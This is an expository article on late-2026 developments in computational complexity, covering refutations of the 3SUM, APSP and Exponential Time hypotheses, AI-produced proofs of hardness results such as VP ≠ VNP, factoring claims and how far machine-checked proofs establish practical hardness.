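The 3SUM problem is to decide whether three of n given numbers sum to zero. The textbook algorithm sorts the numbers and then, for each number x, looks for two others that sum to −x. For example, if the list is −7, −3, 1, 2, 5, 8 and x = −7, the other two must sum to 7. The algorithm starts with the outermost remaining pair, −3 and 8. Their sum is too small, so it replaces −3 with the next number up. Now 1 + 8 is too large, so it replaces 8 with the next number down. Then 1 + 5 is too small, and 2 + 5 = 7 is a solution. Each step discards a number, so each x takes at most about n steps and the whole search takes at most about n². The 3SUM hypothesis was that no algorithm solves the problem in O(n^(2−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. Researchers had improved the textbook algorithm only by factors that grow like powers of log n.

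All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest distance between every two of n points in a network. The textbook algorithm goes through the points one at a time and checks, for each pair, whether a detour through that point is shorter than the best route so far, for a total of n³ checks. The APSP hypothesis was that no algorithm solves the problem in O(n^(3−ε)) steps for any ε > 0.

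Alman and Vassilevska Williams solve 3SUM in O(n^1.9992) steps and APSP in O(n^2.9995), for whole numbers of moderate size. This refutes the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses, which ruled out any fixed saving in the exponent, however small. The savings are so small that, ignoring constant factors, the 3SUM algorithm is twice as fast as the textbook one only when n reaches 2^1250, or about 10^376.

Both problems reduce to the triangle-finding problem from the previous section, for which fast matrix multiplication had seemed useless. The new algorithm computes selected entries of the product of a tall matrix with N rows and D columns and a wide one with D rows and N columns, where D is much smaller than N. Each entry counts the triangles through one pair of vertices, and about N²/√D of the N² entries are wanted. Suppose D is 10,000. Computing the wanted entries one by one takes about 100N² operations,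 and computing the whole product takes roughly N². The new method takes about 0.56N², again ignoring constants. (It works at this rate only if N is at least D¹⁸, or 10⁷² in this case.)

The saving comes from a matrix multiplication algorithm that Don Coppersmith published in 1982. The new method runs this algorithm but skips every operation that contributes only to unwanted entries. Most matrix multiplication algorithms gain little from such pruning, but it helps Coppersmith's because his algorithm uses an unusually sparse identity by Arnold Schönhage. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same idea with later identities and failed. Failing because they chose the wrong identity is much weaker evidence of hardness than the decades of failure had seemed to be.

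Unconditional lower bounds for both problems already existed, but only in restricted models. For example, 3SUM requires on the order of n² tests if an algorithm can learn about the numbers only by testing the signs of simple expressions in three of them at a time. These theorems still hold because the new algorithm works outside the restricted models, much as radix sort works outside the comparison model used to prove the sorting bound. It scrambles the numbers by taking remainders and then counts triangles in an unweighted graph.

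Within weeks, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) published a shorter refutation, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k*. The paper, posted on November 17, gives a randomised 3SUM algorithm that takes about five pages to describe in full. The algorithm uses the fact that adding two binary numbers involves no carrying if they never have a 1 in the same position, as with 5 (101) and 2 (010), which sum to 7 (111). If we treat each number as the set of positions where it has a 1, adding two such numbers is the same as taking the union of two disjoint sets. Most pairs do overlap, so the algorithm scrambles the numbers at random many times, until any solution has probably become a disjoint pair at least once. It then counts the disjoint pairs whose union is a wanted set, using a table of partial sums and filling in only the entries those sets require.

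Four researchers had published that last technique in 2010, for a different purpose. Jesper Nederlof told Chan and colleagues that at a 2022 workshop he had circulated an unpublished note with ideas similar to the rest of the reduction. Much of what was needed to refute the 3SUM hypothesis was therefore available for years before anyone combined it.

The same approach also refutes most extensions of the hypothesis. The k-SUM problem is to find k numbers that sum to zero, and the old hypothesis was that this takes about n^⌈k/2⌉ steps, where ⌈k/2⌉ is k/2 rounded up, or about n³ for five numbers. Chan and colleagues lower the exponent slightly for every odd k, at least for whole numbers and randomised algorithms. Their result leaves even k open, including the n² bound for four numbers.

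### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999, Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(cn) steps. This conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), allows algorithms much faster than trying all 2ⁿ assignments, and the best ones took about 1.31ⁿ steps. Hundreds of papers used ETH to derive lower bounds for other problems.

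On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted it. For any fixed clause length k, their algorithms count the satisfying assignments of a formula in

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

steps. Divide the exponent by n, and the result tends to zero as n grows, though extremely slowly. If we ignore the hidden constant, log log n / √(log n) is about 0.66 for n = 2^100, 0.13 for n = 2^10,000 and 0.02 for n = 2^1,000,000.

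The strong form, SETH, is also refuted in its usual version, which is that for every ε > 0 there is some clause length k for which satisfiability takes at least 2^((1−ε)n) steps. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) point out in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that a variant without any limit on clause length remains open. The reduction from CNF-SAT to Orthogonal Vectors can start from this variant if the vectors may have as many positions as the formula has clauses, so the lower bound of roughly N² for that problem still has some support.

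*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) gives the clearest account of Anthropic's algorithm, which turns counting satisfying assignments into a sum over a network. For example, the network for the formula (x OR y) AND (y OR z) AND (z OR x) has one node for each clause. An edge joins each pair of nodes and carries the value of the variable they share. Each node has a table that gives 1 if its clause is true for the values on its edges, and 0 otherwise. For each of the eight settings of the three edges, the product of the three table entries is 1 if all clauses are true, and 0 otherwise. The sum of the eight products is therefore the number of satisfying assignments, which is four.

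The general version has K nodes, each joined to all the others, and a string of bits on every edge. Adding up all the products directly takes 2ˢ steps, where S is the total number of bits on the edges. The algorithm does better in the following way:

- It takes the condition that the two ends of certain edges carry equal strings and rewrites it as a sum of simpler terms, some with minus signs.
- For each term it merges groups of nodes in whatever order is cheapest for that term. This leaves a smaller network of the same kind.
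- It applies the same procedure to the smaller network.

Each extra level squares the number of nodes K that the algorithm can handle and multiplies the exponent per bit by a constant factor, 1/√2 in the best version. Squaring K doubles log K, so the exponent per bit shrinks like 1/√(log K). To make it ten times smaller, log K has to grow a hundredfold, for example from K = 10 to K = 10^100. A network with K nodes has about K²/2 edges with at least one bit each, so if a formula has few clauses, K can grow only about as fast as √n. This gives the √(log n) in the running time. The factor log log n comes from first reducing a general formula to formulas with few clauses.

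### How far people have checked it

Lean has verified both refutations. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, OpenAI's formal proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than its paper does, but the bound still refutes ETH. Anthropic's formal proof is about 152,000 lines long. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams told AFP, in an interview carried by The Standard, that they are helping to organise an independent review. They had apparently not announced a verdict by early December.

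Researchers differ in how they describe the refutation in the meantime. Brunner and colleagues call ETH false without qualification, while Molter, writing in November, still adds "if the reported bounds hold". Some caution is reasonable, because proofs are generally being machine-checked faster than people can read them. Леви, in *Математика с ИИ ускорилась*, a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, cites a count by which the Lean community had confirmed only one of at least twelve recent AI proofs by November 30. Even so, it would be surprising if ETH turned out to be true. Two companies found different algorithms, Lean accepted both, and outsiders have since rebuilt parts of the argument. The most likely remaining error is a formal statement that doesn't quite match the claim, and people can check a statement far faster than 152,000 lines of proof.

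Williams, who had publicly doubted ETH for years, told AFP that he felt vindicated. Impagliazzo was less pleased, because he would have preferred the algorithm to come from a human, who could have explained the thinking behind it.

### What replaced it

NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, relaying a WIRED report, quotes Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, as saying that about 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need another look. Many papers seem to be only slightly affected. Brunner and colleagues, who publish as the MIT Hardness Group, propose going back to an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt suggested in 1990. Under SH, no algorithm solves CNF-SAT on formulas of length L in O(2^(L^(1−ε))) steps for any ε > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict SH,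 because the exponent in their running time, n log log n / √(log n), eventually exceeds n^(1−ε) for every fixed ε > 0.

Brunner and colleagues prove that existing reductions still give lower bounds under SH, usually with a slightly smaller exponent. Three rows of their table show the range (each bound leaves out factors polynomial in the input length, and ε can be any positive constant):

| Problem | Running time that ETH ruled out | Running time that SH rules out |
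|---|---|---|
| Independent Set, n vertices | 2^(o(n)) | 2^(O(n^(1−ε))) |
| Hamiltonian cycle, planar graph with n vertices | 2^(o(√n)) | 2^(O(n^(1/2−ε))) |
| k × k Clique | 2^(o(k log k)) | 2^(O(k^(1−ε))) |

The task in the second row is to find a round trip that visits every vertex once in a graph drawn without crossing edges. The reduction turns a formula of size s into a graph with about s² vertices. An algorithm that took 2^(n^0.49) steps on an n-vertex graph would therefore solve the formula in about 2^(s^0.98) steps, which SH rules out.

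In the third row of the table, SH gives a much weaker bound than ETH. The vertices form a grid with k rows of k, and the task is to find a clique with one vertex from each row. Trying every choice takes kᵏ steps, or 2^(k log k), and under ETH no algorithm could improve the exponent by more than a constant factor. SH doesn't distinguish k log k from k, so it doesn't rule out an algorithm that takes 2ᵏ steps. With 20 rows, that would be about a million steps, while trying every choice takes about 10²⁶. Other bounds that depended on a logarithmic factor in the exponent weaken in the same way, including those for colouring treelike graphs or routing disjoint paths in them.

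Molter, as described above, recovers many of the lost sharp bounds from FPT ≠ W[1]. Szeider proposed assuming that k × k Clique needs 2^(Ω(k log k)) steps, since nobody knows how to refute that in general with the new algorithms. From this he recovers several of the other lost bounds. Li proposed a family of hypotheses, indexed by a constant c, that CNF-SAT takes more than 2^(L/(log L)ᶜ) steps. The new algorithms refute these hypotheses for c below 1/2 but not for larger c.

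The last two proposals help organize the literature, but they are weak evidence of hardness because each was chosen to lie just beyond the reach of an algorithm a few weeks old. The evidence for SH is stronger. Any algorithm that refuted SH would also have refuted ETH, so every failed attack on ETH before October was also a failed attack on SH. However, known algorithms are now closer to refuting SH than they were, and Brunner and colleagues already discuss what to assume if it fails.

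### The crossover analysis

None of this makes any actual 3-SAT instance easier to solve. Majdoddin estimates that the proven running time of Anthropic's published algorithm for general 3-SAT first beats the best earlier methods at about 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables. He lowers this to about 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) by improving individual steps. For OpenAI's main algorithm, he cites a calculation by Szeider that it does no better than exhaustive search below about 2^(1.09 × 10¹⁰) variables.

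Better engineering would not close the gap for one family of these methods. Majdoddin defines "grid algorithms" as those that arrange the nodes in a grid at each level and merge them along rows and columns, a class that includes Anthropic's recursion. He proves that the exponent per bit of any such algorithm is at least 1/log₂ K. To beat existing methods on general 3-SAT, the exponent has to fall to the order of 1/10,000, so log₂ K must be in the thousands. So no grid algorithm, whatever its constants, gains anything below about 2^6000 variables, a number with about 1,800 digits.

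Majdoddin wrote this single-author preprint with Anthropic's models, and its running times include only the largest term. Other people's calculations agree with some of its figures. The limit of 2^6000 doesn't apply to OpenAI's algorithm, which is outside the class, or to methods nobody has found yet. Majdoddin also shows that no algorithm in a related class, with two merges of equal-sized groups, can run in 2^(n^(1−c)) steps for any fixed c > 0. This modestly supports SH, because this kind of algorithm cannot refute it.

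By contrast, ordinary software uses Karatsuba's method for numbers of a few hundred digits, so Kolmogorov was wrong about multiplication in practice as well as in the limit. Anyone who inferred from ETH that large 3-SAT instances are out of reach in the worst case relied on a false premise, but no published algorithm contradicts that practical conclusion. The conclusion now needs other support, and asymptotic hypotheses were never good support for claims about particular input sizes.

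### What has been published about encryption

Breaking encryption would take far more than refuting ETH. An algorithm whose exponent is only slightly below n leaves large keys safe. Impagliazzo told AFP that the current result does not threaten security, though extensions of it might one day require stronger encryption.

*Deterministic Factoring in Time N^(o(1))* (Rousseau, 2026) reuses the method's counting technique to prove that a deterministic algorithm can find the smallest prime factor of an n-bit number in at most C·2^(n/k) steps for every k, where C depends on k. The best earlier deterministic guarantee was roughly 2^(n/5) steps. Rousseau posted the result on October 29 with a 35,000-line Lean proof and no explanation for human readers. The result matters little for security because attackers can use randomness and unproven methods, which are much faster.

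Google's claim, published on November 25, concerns randomised algorithms for factoring an integer N. Factoring times usually take the form L[a, c], which stands for e to the power c · (ln N)ᵃ · (ln ln N)^(1−a). According to Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026), an AI system called Cogentic improved the best proven bound from L[1/2, 1], which had stood since 1992, to L[1/3, 105]. The general number field sieve, the method used in practice, appears to run in about L[1/3, 1.92], but nobody has proved that it always does.

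The constant 105 makes the new guarantee useless for real keys. RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, depends on the difficulty of factoring a 2,048-bit number. If we ignore lower-order terms, the sieve needs about 10³⁵ steps for a number this size. The 1992 bound gives 10⁴⁴ steps and the new one about 10¹⁹⁰⁰, which is far worse than trying every possible factor. The new bound becomes better than the 1992 bound only at about 60 trillion bits. Google had not released the Lean files when it published the paper, and Леви reports that nobody had checked the result independently. Another of Google's papers improves a bound for discrete logarithms, but 杨 (2026), in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文*, notes that the improvement applies to number systems that cryptographers stopped using after 2014.

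The published result closest to systems in use is the quantum algorithm for module lattices that Anthropic released on November 30. It does not break the current standards, for the reasons given in the previous section.

The rest is rumour. On November 24, Aaronson wrote that he had heard many rumours of a fast factoring method at one or both of the leading companies. Infobae reports that he then warned that these were only rumours, and that what he felt nearly sure of fell far short of fast factoring. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation as of November 25. Four days later, Elon Musk wrote that he had heard "from a few people" that a laboratory had broken RSA-2048, and Germany's federal cybersecurity agency said it was reviewing the matter. Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026), a repost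 of a news story, also quotes the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen the result that Anthropic was about to publish and said that it did not concern RSA. The title of that result, which leaked the same day, was about lattices, which accounts for one of the rumours. Nobody has published an algorithm, a proof or a factored key to support the claim about RSA.

The largest number from the public RSA challenges mentioned in the same story has 896 bits. An Anthropic engineer factored it in September with help from Claude and up to 2,048 graphics chips. By the usual estimate for the sieve, a 2,048-bit number would take tens of billions of times as much work.

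A polynomial-time factoring algorithm would refute the assumption behind RSA, but it might not break any keys at first. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* gives the example of an algorithm that takes n¹⁰ steps for an n-bit key. A 2,048-bit key would take about 1.3 × 10³³ steps, or 41 million years on a machine that performs a billion billion steps per second.

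## Hardness conjectures that were proved

In the autumn of 2026 AI systems also produced proofs that some problems are hard. On October 6 OpenAI released mathematics that included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. On November 23 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP. A day later OpenAI claimed to have determined exactly how fast the number of operations needed to multiply matrices grows with their size.

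### Unique games

The conjecture concerns systems of equations such as x − y = 1, y − z = 2 and x − z = 3, modulo a prime p, so only remainders after division by p count. If all the equations can hold at once, the system is easy to solve. With p = 5, we can set z = 0, which forces y = 2 and then x = 3. The conjecture gets its name because, in each equation, the value of one variable leaves a unique value for the other.

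The method fails if some equations are wrong, because one wrong equation spoils every value derived from it. When 1% of the equations are wrong, a chain of 100 equations has about a 37% chance of containing no error.

Dana Moshkovitz of the University of Texas at Austin has worked on the conjecture since about 2009. Aaronson's *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (2026) gives her statement of it, which is that for a large enough constant p, finding an assignment that satisfies 1% of the equations is NP-hard even when some assignment satisfies 99%. (A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it.) A random assignment satisfies about one equation in p, or 0.1% for p = 1,009, so the 1% target is only modestly better than guessing. The full conjecture is the same claim for percentages arbitrarily close to 100 and 0, with p chosen accordingly.

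### What it implies for approximation

Many optimisation problems are NP-hard to solve exactly, but an approximate answer may be good enough. The Max Cut problem is to divide the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a polynomial-time method that, for any graph, achieves on average at least 0.878 of the maximum.

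On a ring of five vertices, it works like this:

1. Give each vertex a direction, and make neighbours point as nearly opposite ways as possible. For the ring, the best arrangement puts neighbours 144° apart.
2. Score each edge (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between its ends. Each edge scores 0.905, for a total of 4.52. The total is never below the true maximum, which here is 4.
3. Draw a random line through the centre and put the vertices on each side of it in one group. The line separates two directions 144° apart with probability 144/180 = 0.8, so on average it cuts four edges.

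The average cut is 4/4.52 = 0.88 of the score. For other angles the ratio can be slightly lower, but never below 0.878. Step 1 uses semidefinite programming, a general technique for relaxing a yes-or-no choice into a choice of direction.

If the Unique Games Conjecture is true, guaranteeing a cut at least 0.879 times the maximum is NP-hard. Without the conjecture, the best hardness result covered only fractions above 16/17, or about 0.941, and nobody knew whether an efficient method could guarantee a fraction between the two. The conjecture also implies that semidefinite programming is the best approximation method for a whole class of problems that includes Max Cut. Moshkovitz noted that OpenAI's release also proves the optimal bounds for this class directly, so they would still hold if the proof of the conjecture contained an error.

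All these bounds are still conditional. A proof of the conjecture shows that a fast algorithm for unique games would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. If P = NP, that theorem still holds, but unique games are easy. Even if P ≠ NP, unique games are easier than 3-SAT appears to be. In 2010 Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer found an algorithm for unique games that takes roughly 2^(nᵟ) steps, where δ approaches zero as the satisfiable share of the equations approaches 100%. Some researchers had taken that speed as a reason to doubt the conjecture.

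### How far people have got with the proof

OpenAI published a Lean formalisation with its write-up. Moshkovitz found the write-up almost unreadable without AI help. On the first evening she complained of unclear passages and irrelevant citations, and of "alien craziness" at the centre of the argument. Over the following weeks she studied it with Khot, Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer and other colleagues, using GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. By the end of October she had given two talks on it in Berkeley and was preparing a two-hour talk for November 4 in Austin.

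Moshkovitz says the new idea lies in an error-correcting code. Reductions of this kind replace each value in the original problem with a long string, so that a test reading only a couple of positions will usually detect a string that encodes no value. The standard choice, the long code, has a position for every yes-or-no function of the value, which is about 10³⁰⁸ positions for a ten-bit value. The Hadamard code has positions only for the linear functions, so it needs 1,024 for the same value. Moshkovitz calls the new construction "Hadamard with a noise test". She planned to explain in Austin how it fits into the reduction and to sketch why the test works.

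The proof is machine-checked, and some of the people best qualified to judge it have a working understanding of it. Her talk was nevertheless titled *The Unique Games Conjecture – Proved (!!?)*. She also suspected, at least at first, that a more natural code might give another proof.

### The determinant and the permanent

Leslie Valiant proposed VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about arithmetic circuits, in 1979. An arithmetic circuit combines variables and constants using addition and multiplication gates. It must produce the right polynomial, so its output has to be correct for all numbers, not just 0 and 1.

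The standard examples are two polynomials in the entries of a square matrix. For the 3 × 3 matrix with rows (a, b, c), (d, e, f) and (g, h, i), they are:

- determinant: aei + bfg + cdh − ceg − bdi − afh;
- permanent: aei + bfg + cdh + ceg + bdi + afh.

Each term takes one entry from every row and every column. The matrix with rows (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 10) has determinant −3 and permanent 463.

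We can compute the determinant quickly by subtracting multiples of one row from another, which doesn't change it because the extra terms cancel in pairs. If we subtract four times the first row from the second, and seven times the first from the third, the new rows are (0, −3, −6) and (0, −6, −11), and the determinant is (−3)(−11) − (−6)(−6) = −3. The first of these subtractions alone changes the permanent from 463 to −225, because the permanent has no minus signs to make the extra terms cancel. A 13 × 13 determinant has more than six billion terms, but row subtraction computes it with about 740 multiplications and divisions. The fastest known methods for the permanent of an n × n matrix take about 2ⁿ steps, apart from smaller factors.

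VP is the class of polynomial families, such as the determinant, that have polynomial degree and arithmetic circuits of polynomial size. A family is in VNP if we can write it as a sum of g(x, y), with g in VP, over all 0/1 settings of the extra variables y. For the 3 × 3 permanent, we can use nine extra variables, one for each entry. Then g is zero for all but six of the 512 settings. Those six have a single 1 in each row and column, and for them g is the product of the three entries marked with a 1.

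Valiant proved that the permanent is VNP-complete over every field in which 1 + 1 ≠ 0. (A field is a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.) Any polynomial in VNP can be written as the permanent of a matrix of polynomial size whose entries are variables and constants. Over these fields, VP ≠ VNP is therefore equivalent to the permanent having no polynomial-size circuits. Where 1 + 1 = 0, adding and subtracting are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute.

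### The proofs of November 23

Progress on the conjecture was slow until this year. According to Chukhin and colleagues, the strongest earlier lower bound for general arithmetic circuits was about t log t gates, for a polynomial with t variables and polynomial degree. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's bound for the permanent of an n × n matrix is exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))). OpenAI published a bound of exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4))) about six hours later.

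Both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial, but very slowly. If we set the hidden constant to 1, Anthropic's bound is n to the power (ln n)^(1/3). For n = 1,000 that is about n^1.9, or roughly 500,000 gates for a matrix with a million entries. The exponent does not reach 10 until n is about 10⁴³⁴. These numbers are far below 2ⁿ, so the proofs establish that the permanent is hard but leave open how hard it is.

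Anthropic's *VP ≠ VNP over every field* cannot use the permanent for fields where 1 + 1 = 0, so it relies on another polynomial, the sum over all round trips through n points of the product of the variables on each trip. kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи* reports that the bounds also hold for circuits that only approximate these polynomials.

The bounds also apply to the old question of how large a determinant must be to express a permanent. A 2 × 2 permanent needs only one change of sign, since ad + bc is the determinant of the matrix with rows (a, −b) and (c, d). If an n × n permanent is written as an m × m determinant whose entries are linear expressions, the bounds imply that m is at least exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))). Neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, Ketan Mulmuley's decades-long programme based on symmetry, which aimed at this question directly.

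After a first reading, Aaronson describes the two proofs as similar. Each has an elaborate "compression" or "shortening" step, followed by diagonalization. He expects the diagonalization to let them avoid the natural proofs barrier, but says he cannot yet explain how they get past an algebraic version of relativization.

If he is right, the proofs may not contain the kind of efficient test for easy polynomials that would rule out a natural proofs barrier for arithmetic circuits, so whether that barrier exists is still an open question. The substitution method, an older technique that Garlík and colleagues mention, does not need such a test either.

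*If VNP is hard, then so are equations for it* (Kumar, Ramya and colleagues, 2020) shows that if the permanent needs circuits of exponential size, then no efficient test is zero on all of VNP, which contains VP. This would obstruct natural proofs that some polynomial lies outside VNP. The November bounds are too small to prove that the permanent needs circuits this large, and the result doesn't rule out tests that are zero only on VP.

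Both companies released Lean proofs. Anthropic's release contains 324 files and about 73,000 lines, according to Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026). Root.cz reports that three independently written checkers accepted them. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's documentation: "No human mathematician has checked the proof." Eurasia Review notes that a formal proof of the separation does not necessarily cover the exact size bounds in the papers. The separation is therefore better supported than the exponents 4/3 and 5/4.

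### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Multiplying two n × n matrices by the school method takes n³ multiplications of entries. In 1969 Volker Strassen multiplied 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applied repeatedly to matrices divided into four blocks, his method takes about n^2.81 steps. The matrix-multiplication exponent, ω, is the smallest power that such methods can approach. It is at least 2 because the answer has n² entries. By 2024 researchers had shown that it is at most about 2.371.

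OpenAI's October release lowered the upper bound to 9/4. On November 24 the company claimed a matching lower bound. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) states that, over any field, an arithmetic circuit that multiplies two n × n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, rounded up, no matter how many additions it uses. For n = 10,000 that is 500 million, compared with 100 million entries in the answer and a trillion multiplications by the school method. The bound is weak for small matrices. At n = 2 it gives three multiplications, although seven are necessary.

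The proof is by contradiction and uses a seemingly unrelated problem, checking that none of several lists contains a repeated item. If the exponent of matrix multiplication were below 9/4, circuits for this problem could be smaller than a known lower bound allows.

The strongest kind of hardness result is a lower bound that matches a known upper bound. VP ≠ VNP allows any circuit size from barely superpolynomial to 2ⁿ, but if ω = 9/4, no future method in this model can have a smaller exponent, and known methods already get arbitrarily close to it. The result is also unconditional, but it applies only to arithmetic circuits. A program that uses the digits of the entries could in principle do better, as radix sort beats the lower bound for comparison sorting.

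The same day, OpenAI claimed matching upper and lower bounds on the number of gates needed to compute the Fourier transform of N numbers, a basic operation in signal processing. For circuits whose gates each add multiples of two values, the claimed bound is N(log N)^(1/2) gates, up to a smaller factor. The standard method since the 1960s takes about N log N.

Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that many researchers had been extremely confident that ω = 2. He had doubted it, but only because he saw no strong argument either way. If the new bound stands, those researchers made the opposite mistake from Kolmogorov's, because they expected a faster method that cannot exist.

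This claim has had less scrutiny than the Unique Games proof. The Lean version covers only circuits without division, while the paper allows division. That difference should matter little over infinite fields, where Strassen showed in 1973 how to remove divisions from such circuits without adding multiplications. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* notes that the preprint had not passed independent review and that OpenAI presents such manuscripts as raw research results.

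### Why P versus NP is still open

Computing the permanent with an arithmetic circuit can be hard even when the related yes-or-no question is easy. Suppose a 4 × 4 matrix represents four people and four jobs, with a 1 where a person can do a job and a 0 elsewhere. The permanent counts the ways to give everyone a different job. Deciding whether any such way exists is the perfect matching problem, which is in P.

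Programs can also read individual bits, branch on their values, and use shortcuts that work only for 0 and 1. A lower bound for circuits that can only add and multiply does not apply to programs that do these things.

Peter Bürgisser proved in 2000 that if NP has no polynomial-size circuits, then VP ≠ VNP. Over the complex numbers, his proof assumes the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The converse is not known. Because of Bürgisser's result, complexity theorists have long regarded Valiant's conjecture as an easier problem to solve before P ≠ NP. A proof that VP = VNP would have been evidence against P ≠ NP, so a proof of the opposite is mild evidence for it. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation of ETH, and raised it to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP.

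RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* quotes Varun Kanade of Oxford as expecting the new work to bring a solution to P versus NP closer, though probably only with further new ideas. The problem was still open on December 3, 2026, and the Clay Mathematics Institute listed it as unsolved.

OpenAI's October release did not contain a proof of P ≠ NP, or even of the much weaker statement that NEXP has no polynomial-size circuits. Aaronson assumed the company had tried to prove them. He had heard that its model attempted about 4,000 problems, spending about three hours of computation on each, and solved around 10%. Failure under those conditions is slight evidence that a proof is hard to find, but no evidence about whether 3-SAT is hard to solve.

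### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Lean checks a proof step by step, which removes the usual way long proofs fail. The October release shows why this matters, since Aaronson mentions that one of its results, on the Hodge conjecture, had to be retracted because of a sign error. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes the release's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

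The formal statement and the paper may still not match. In another field, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with the Lean proof released alongside it and found that the two contain different arguments, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thought that the Lean code probably does solve the problem. The theorem may therefore be correct even if the paper, the only version written for people to read, explains a different proof or no proof at all.

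A checked proof of a correctly stated theorem is enough to settle whether a problem is hard. Aaronson now assumes that a proof published by either company is correct unless he learns otherwise, and the record so far makes that a sensible default for results with Lean proofs. But he thinks understanding such proofs might take years. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen likewise presumes, because of Lean, that an AI proof extending his 2016 theorem is correct, but he finds the reasoning OpenAI supplied "interesting but opaque".

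In the meantime, people do not know the reason for the hardness, and knowing it would have practical uses. Theorists understood why shallow circuits cannot compute parity, so they could see that the argument relies on a circuit collapsing when most of its input bits are fixed at random, which general circuits need not do. Razborov and Rudich could formulate their barrier only because they knew what the existing proofs had in common. Nobody can yet make such judgements about the November proofs, including whether their method could extend to P versus NP. Similar techniques gave one company an exponent of 4/3 and the other 5/4, which suggests that both numbers reflect details of the proofs rather than the difficulty of the permanent.

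A formal proof is a good place to start looking for why the permanent is hard, because people can test every step. The determinant has small circuits, so any valid lower bound for the permanent must contain a step that fails for the determinant. When 1 + 1 = 0, the two polynomials are identical, so that step must also rely on 1 and −1 being different. Finding it among the proof's 73,000 lines would be a first answer.

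## When a hardness theorem applies to a practical task

Even a machine-checked proof shows only that a formal problem is hard. People who cite one often have a practical task in mind, such as delivering parcels or training an AI system. A proof assistant such as Lean cannot check whether the theorem applies to that task, because the task has no formal definition.

### The conditions

A theorem shows that a task is hard only if all of these are true:

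1. Anyone who completes the task acceptably has also solved the formal problem, or can quickly turn the result into a solution. Counting the ways to give every worker a different job appears to be very hard, but a manager needs only one of them, and that is easy to find.
2. The theorem covers every method open to the people doing the task. The comparison bound for sorting does not limit a program that reads digits.
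3. They cannot avoid the hard instances. Working out the types in a program written in the language ML takes exponential time in the worst case, yet compilers do it quickly, because people don't write the programs that cause trouble.
4. The bound is large at the sizes that occur. Chess on an n × n board takes exponential time, which implies nothing about the 8 × 8 board. (The new 3-SAT algorithms have the same weakness in reverse, since they save nothing at any size people will meet.)
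5. The task stays hard if we allow small errors. Finding the shortest round trip through places on a flat map is NP-hard, but in 1996 Sanjeev Arora found a polynomial-time method that gets within 1% of the shortest, or within any other fixed percentage.
6. Any assumption behind the theorem is true. Bounds that relied on the 3SUM hypothesis lost their support in October 2026.

If a condition fails, the task may still be hard, but the theorem is no longer a reason to think so.

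Some hardness theorems apply even to small cases. The sorting bound gives an exact number of comparisons for four items, and the theorem below applies to a network of two machines. A forum post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, argues that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, because its results mainly concern the limiting behaviour of deterministic, fully general solutions. That is a fair description of many results, but it leaves out bounds like these.

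### Agreement in an unreliable network

Suppose a bank keeps its accounts on several machines. When a transfer affects more than one of them, they must all record it or all discard it. Otherwise money appears or vanishes. Computer scientists call this the consensus problem. In the version given in the University of Rochester's *The Impossibility of Asynchronous Consensus*, a set of course notes, each machine proposes a value and a protocol must meet three requirements:

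- termination: every working machine decides on a value in finite time;
- agreement: they all decide on the same value;
- validity: one of them proposed that value.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus in an asynchronous network if even one machine may stop without warning. In such a network, there is no limit on how slowly a machine may run or how long a message may take. The machines have no synchronised clocks and no way to detect a failure, so a machine waiting for a message cannot tell whether the sender has stopped or is only slow.

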